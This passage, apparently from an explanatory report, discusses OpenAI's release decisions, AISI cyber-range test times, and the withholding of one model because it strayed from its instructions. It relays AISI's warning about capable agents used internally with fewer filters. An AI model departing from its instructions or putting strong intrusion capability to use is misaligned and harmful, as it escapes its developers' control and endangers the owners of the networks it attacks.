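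TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version typically completed the hardest simulated network in 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. So OpenAI held back one model because of its behaviour and soon afterwards released another that was better at cyberattacks than the model already on sale. Cyber capability alone would have given no reason to expect these decisions.

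Capability still mattered to the decision about GPT-6.1. If a model strays from its instructions but can barely write a working program, a developer might release it with a warning. The same behaviour is much more serious in a model that can break into well-protected networks. Shelving the release removed only some opportunities for harm, because a developer can keep using a model internally. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents in research settings, where they can have more access and fewer filters than the public versions.
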